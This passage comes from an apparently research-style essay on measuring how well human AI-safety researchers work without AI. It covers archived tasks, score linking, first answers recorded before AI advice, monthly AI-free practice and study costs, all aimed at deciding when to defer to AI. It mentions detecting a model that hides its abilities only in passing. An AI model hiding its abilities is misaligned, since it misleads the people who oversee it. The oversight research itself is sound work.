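The Critical threshold drew a similar criticism in May 2026. OpenAI defines a "generational" improvement only by example (from its o1 model to o3) and doesn't say how many months "several" means. If "several" means six, the company would have made as much progress as two and a half years at the 2024 pace would have produced before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

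The pace of progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a model to a given standard every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval). If someone measured the pace in 2024 and again today, with independent errors of that size, a measured fivefold acceleration could really be anything from about 2 to 11 times. This would show that progress had sped up, but not that it had sped up at least fivefold. The estimate also covers only the first stage of training, and many recent gains have come from later stages.

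One suggested replacement is to halt development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. This is more concrete, but two months is about 340 working hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At $150 an hour, a single human attempt at a two-month task would cost about $50,000. The new threshold would depend on the kind of human data METR already finds hardest to get.

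### Archived tasks

A frozen baseline is more useful if it includes the tasks. A laboratory gives people a set of tasks, stores their answers and keeps the tasks out of AI training data. It can then test each new model on the same tasks without recruiting more people, as Wang did with *TASTE*.

The archive should contain each person's raw answers and a record of what help they had, since missing labels alone reversed one of Shi and colleagues' results. It should also contain the instructions, time limits and scoring rules, so that new participants can take the same test later.

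The archived tasks are hard to keep secret because every test sends them to a model, often on another company's computers, and every new participant sees them. A laboratory could limit this exposure by dividing the archive and using only one part each year, though scores would be noisier with fewer tasks.

Even a secret task gets easier with time. A question about how to detect a model that hides its abilities may have been hard in 2024, but by 2028 introductory courses could teach the answer. An AI trained in 2028 could then beat the 2024 researchers by repeating what the field has learned since. New human participants would also benefit from this knowledge, so their scores could stay level even if people had become worse at solving new problems.

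Eventually the scores also bunch at the top. If people scored 90% in 2024 and the last three models scored 98%, 99% and 99%, the archive can't show which model is best at the harder problems researchers now face.

### Unpublished research

Redwood Research suggests unpublished research as another source of archived material. It mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose unpublished work may resemble the research that is hardest to check. A developer could give an AI the question behind a piece of this work and see whether the AI reproduces the findings or improves on them.

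Some unpublished safety research could predate modern AI help, unlike the human research that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI used. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

But a finished piece of research is only one result, so it doesn't show how many other people would have failed, and there may be no record of how long it took. Researchers may also have left weaker work unpublished. An AI that reached a different conclusion might be right, so someone would still have to judge its work rather than just compare it with the original findings.

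To use published research as a human reference, Redwood Research proposes controlling what the AI has learned. A developer could filter a past result out of the training data, or train a model only on data from before a certain date, and then ask it to rediscover the result. The developer could also test the AI in a field where people can judge work better than they can in AI safety, such as string theory. But a model trained on less data might be weaker than the one the developer wants to defer to, and skill in physics may not carry over to safety research. Redwood's essay reports no trial of these proposals.

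### Linking old scores to new ones

Because old tasks get stale, a laboratory has to write new ones. But if people score 70% on the 2024 tasks and a different group scores 55% on the 2028 tasks, either the people got worse or the tasks got harder. To separate the two, the laboratory can give the 2028 group some of the old tasks as well:

2024 group's expected score on new tasks = its score on old tasks + (2028 group's score on new tasks − 2028 group's score on old tasks)

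Suppose the 2028 group, which scored 55% on the new tasks, scores 62% on the old ones. The new tasks are then 7 points harder for the same people, so the 2024 group, which scored 70% on the old tasks, would have scored about 63% on the new ones. Of the 15-point drop from 70% to 55%, 8 points come from the people and 7 from the tasks. A developer who wanted to hold AI to the 2024 standard would set the threshold on the new test at 63%, not 55%.

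This assumes that the new tasks would have been harder by the same amount for both groups. If the old tasks have leaked or their answers have become common knowledge, the method errs in a dangerous direction, because it sets the threshold too low. Suppose familiarity raised the 2028 group's score on the old tasks from 62% to 67%. The estimate for the 2024 group would fall to 58%, so the threshold would be 5 points too low, and most of the decline in people's skill would be mistaken for an increase in task difficulty.

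The link also adds noise. If each of the three scores came from 600 independent judgements, the 63% estimate would be uncertain by about 7 points either way.

School testing programmes have linked scores like this for decades, but the links can be fragile. In 1986 the US national reading assessment found an implausibly sharp fall in scores. Investigators traced much of the fall to changes in the order and timing of the questions, although many of the questions were the same. A laboratory that repeats old tasks should therefore present them exactly as before. It should probably also start collecting scores now, because it can't collect 2026 scores later.

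### New work without AI

Links need new participants who will work without AI, and METR's second developer study shows how hard such people can be to find. METR has listed several changes that might help.

| Change | What it could fix | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive sessions | People may accept a day without AI more readily than months of it | Long tasks don't fit |
| Higher pay | Fewer people refuse or hold tasks back | Costs more |
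| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold the tasks on which AI helps most | People work on unfamiliar problems |
| Each person works either with AI or without it throughout | Removes some of the selection of tasks | More people may refuse, and the study needs more participants for the same precision |

The first three changes seem easy to combine. A fixed session also limits how much time a participant can lose. An AI-free job in METR's study could take a developer many extra hours, but a paid four-hour session takes four hours whatever happens.

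A laboratory that wants just a human baseline also has an easier job than METR because it needs only people working without AI. METR needed comparable work with and without AI, since it wanted to know how much time AI saves.

Other studies have used parts of this design. Shen and Tamkin's trial used short, fixed tasks and assigned each person to one condition. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts gave up AI only for the skill under test, which researchers may find easier to accept.

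Better pay won't persuade everyone, so a laboratory should also find out how the people who refuse differ from those who agree. It could randomly offer half the people it invites $150 an hour and the other half $400. Suppose 30 out of 100 accept the lower offer and score 70% on average, while 60 out of 100 accept the higher one and score 74%. The 30 extra people must have averaged about 78%, so the cheaper study would have missed some of the best researchers and set the baseline too low. Higher pay might also make people work harder, so the laboratory should pay everyone $400 once they have accepted. It still wouldn't know how well the 40 who refuse $400 would have scored.

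### Recording people's answers before they see the AI's

People who won't give up AI for a day may still be willing to answer a question before they look at the AI's answer. Their answers before and after seeing it give an unassisted score and a team score for the same person on the same question.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, used such first answers to measure how much bad advice harms people's decisions. He recruited no new participants, but reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 people in total. For the questions on which the AI was wrong, he calculated

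change due to advice = accuracy of final answers − accuracy of first answers

In a study of judgements about art, 244 people were right 51% of the time before they saw the AI's wrong advice and 34% afterwards. In another study, the accuracy of 223 people with an average of more than 15 years' experience in dermatology fell from 51% to 44%. The two groups began at the same level on these questions, but their final answers alone would have made them seem different in skill.

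A study of trip planning shows how the opposite mistake could happen. On questions where the advice was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across conditions, but the accuracy of people's first answers varied almost as much. On average, accuracy fell by less than 2 points after the advice. Someone who saw only the final answers would naturally have concluded that people were much more easily misled in some conditions than in others.

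The method can also distinguish a decline in people from a decline in the AI. In a chess study, the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% correct after 20 of the 30 moves. Players' final choices were good 70% of the time just before the change and 21% just after it, then recovered to 33%. Their own first choices showed no comparable fall, so they could still play as well as before but had kept following advice that was now mostly wrong.

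This is valuable to a developer considering deference because it measures both how well people do alone and whether they can resist the AI's mistakes. But it should also record how well people do when the AI is right. In the art study, people who kept more of their accuracy under bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good, so some may have been ignoring the advice.

People may put less effort into a first answer if they know help is coming, which would make the unassisted baseline too low. A bonus for correct first answers should reduce this problem. A laboratory could measure the problem by telling a random group that they will get no AI, then comparing their first answers with those of people who expect help.

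The method suits short judgements, such as choosing between two proposals, much better than research that takes weeks. Researchers could still write down a plan or predict a result before they open an AI tool, but nobody would do a whole project twice. And a first answer given without AI still reflects the person's history of using it.

### People who use little AI

Testing people who rarely use AI would come closer to measuring what researchers can do without a history of using it, but there are few of them. Tasks done without AI were already rare in the Atria Dawn records, and researchers who avoid AI altogether are probably even rarer.

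People's reasons for avoiding AI could bias the score in either direction. Some may be so good at their work that AI helps them little, while others may be slow to adopt any new method. Some may work in areas of theory where AI was less useful until recently. AI safety researchers also learn how AI behaves partly by using it, so someone who has hardly used a recent model may be worse at predicting its faults, even if their general judgement is excellent.

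Earlier test scores would help show whether a low baseline from people who avoid AI comes from working without it or from differences that already existed. For example, a fellowship programme that had tested applicants in 2022 could compare those who later used AI heavily with those who had the same score and didn't. The two groups might still differ in ways the test had missed.

### Regular practice without AI

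A company could instead try to preserve its researchers' skills by having everyone work without AI for a day each month. This would also make testing easier, because people would already be used to working without AI and would find it harder to refuse.

Airlines have faced a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automated flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and it encouraged airlines to promote manual flying where appropriate. US regulations now also require airline pilots to train in a simulator on manually flown manoeuvres such as slow flight, departures and arrivals.

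There is some evidence that practice matters. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach in a simulator, and those with more practice generally flew it more accurately. But the pilots weren't randomly assigned to get more practice, so the study isn't evidence that the regulator's recommendation worked. Long-haul pilots, for example, make fewer landings than short-haul pilots and also differ from them in other ways.

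An earlier experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that the thinking automation takes over needs more practice than manual skills do. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely used those skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing when an instrument had failed.

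If research is similar to flying, writing code by hand once a month may protect the wrong skill. Practising choosing experiments, interpreting surprising results and looking for mistakes without AI would be more important. The comparison is loose, since safety research doesn't have a stable set of procedures as flying does. Pilots also practise for emergencies in which they have only seconds to take over, while researchers would often have days.

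Working without AI one day a month would reduce output only modestly. If the median estimates of AI's value in METR's survey are right, people produce 29% to 50% less value on a day without AI, so one such day in a month of 21 working days would reduce the month's output by about 1.4% to 2.4%. The loss would grow as AI improved, and a company in a close race might drop the practice when it mattered most.

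There seems to be no published trial of this among AI researchers. If a company tried it, its researchers' scores would be a good guide to whether they could take work back from an AI, but a poor guide to whether researchers elsewhere who never practise could do so.

### What a baseline costs

Human baselines are cheap by the standards of AI companies. Researchers' time for the 30 ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues would have cost at most $36,000, at up to eight hours per idea and $150 an hour. This excludes expert review and the cost of running the methods. At the median rate for October 2026, 15 OpenAI researchers use $36,000 worth of AI in a day.

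Detecting a change in the baseline costs more than measuring it once. For two rounds of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly

judgements per round = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p₁* is the score in the first round and *p₂* the score in the second. The table applies this to the 77% agreement found on *TASTE*. It assumes that a judgement takes 20 minutes (ten for each of two proposals) and costs $150 an hour.

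| Fall in agreement | Independent judgements per round | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| 77% to 67% | About 310 | About $16,000 |
| 77% to 72% | About 1,200 | About $60,000 |
| 77% to 74% | About 3,200 | About $160,000 |

These costs are optimistic because they treat every judgement as usable. Baig and colleagues ended up with 92 pairs for *TASTE* after their raters spent a total of about 90 hours, including discussions. At that rate, 1,200 pairs would take nearly 1,200 hours and cost about $176,000.

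The judgements also need to be independent, and answers from the same person usually aren't, because some people are consistently better than others. The number of judgements has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of judgements each person makes and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are. If *ρ* is 0.05, 40 people making 30 judgements each would provide only as much information as about 490 independent ones. To reach the equivalent of 1,200, a laboratory would need about 98 people making 30 judgements each, or 174 people making 10 each. The second option takes about 40% fewer hours but nearly twice as many researchers.

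Testing the same people in both rounds would reduce these numbers, by about half if their results in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.5. But some would leave the field or refuse to come back, and the rest might remember the tasks. Even with this reduction, a laboratory that wanted to detect a five-point fall would need many times as many safety researchers as *TASTE* had, all willing to work without AI.
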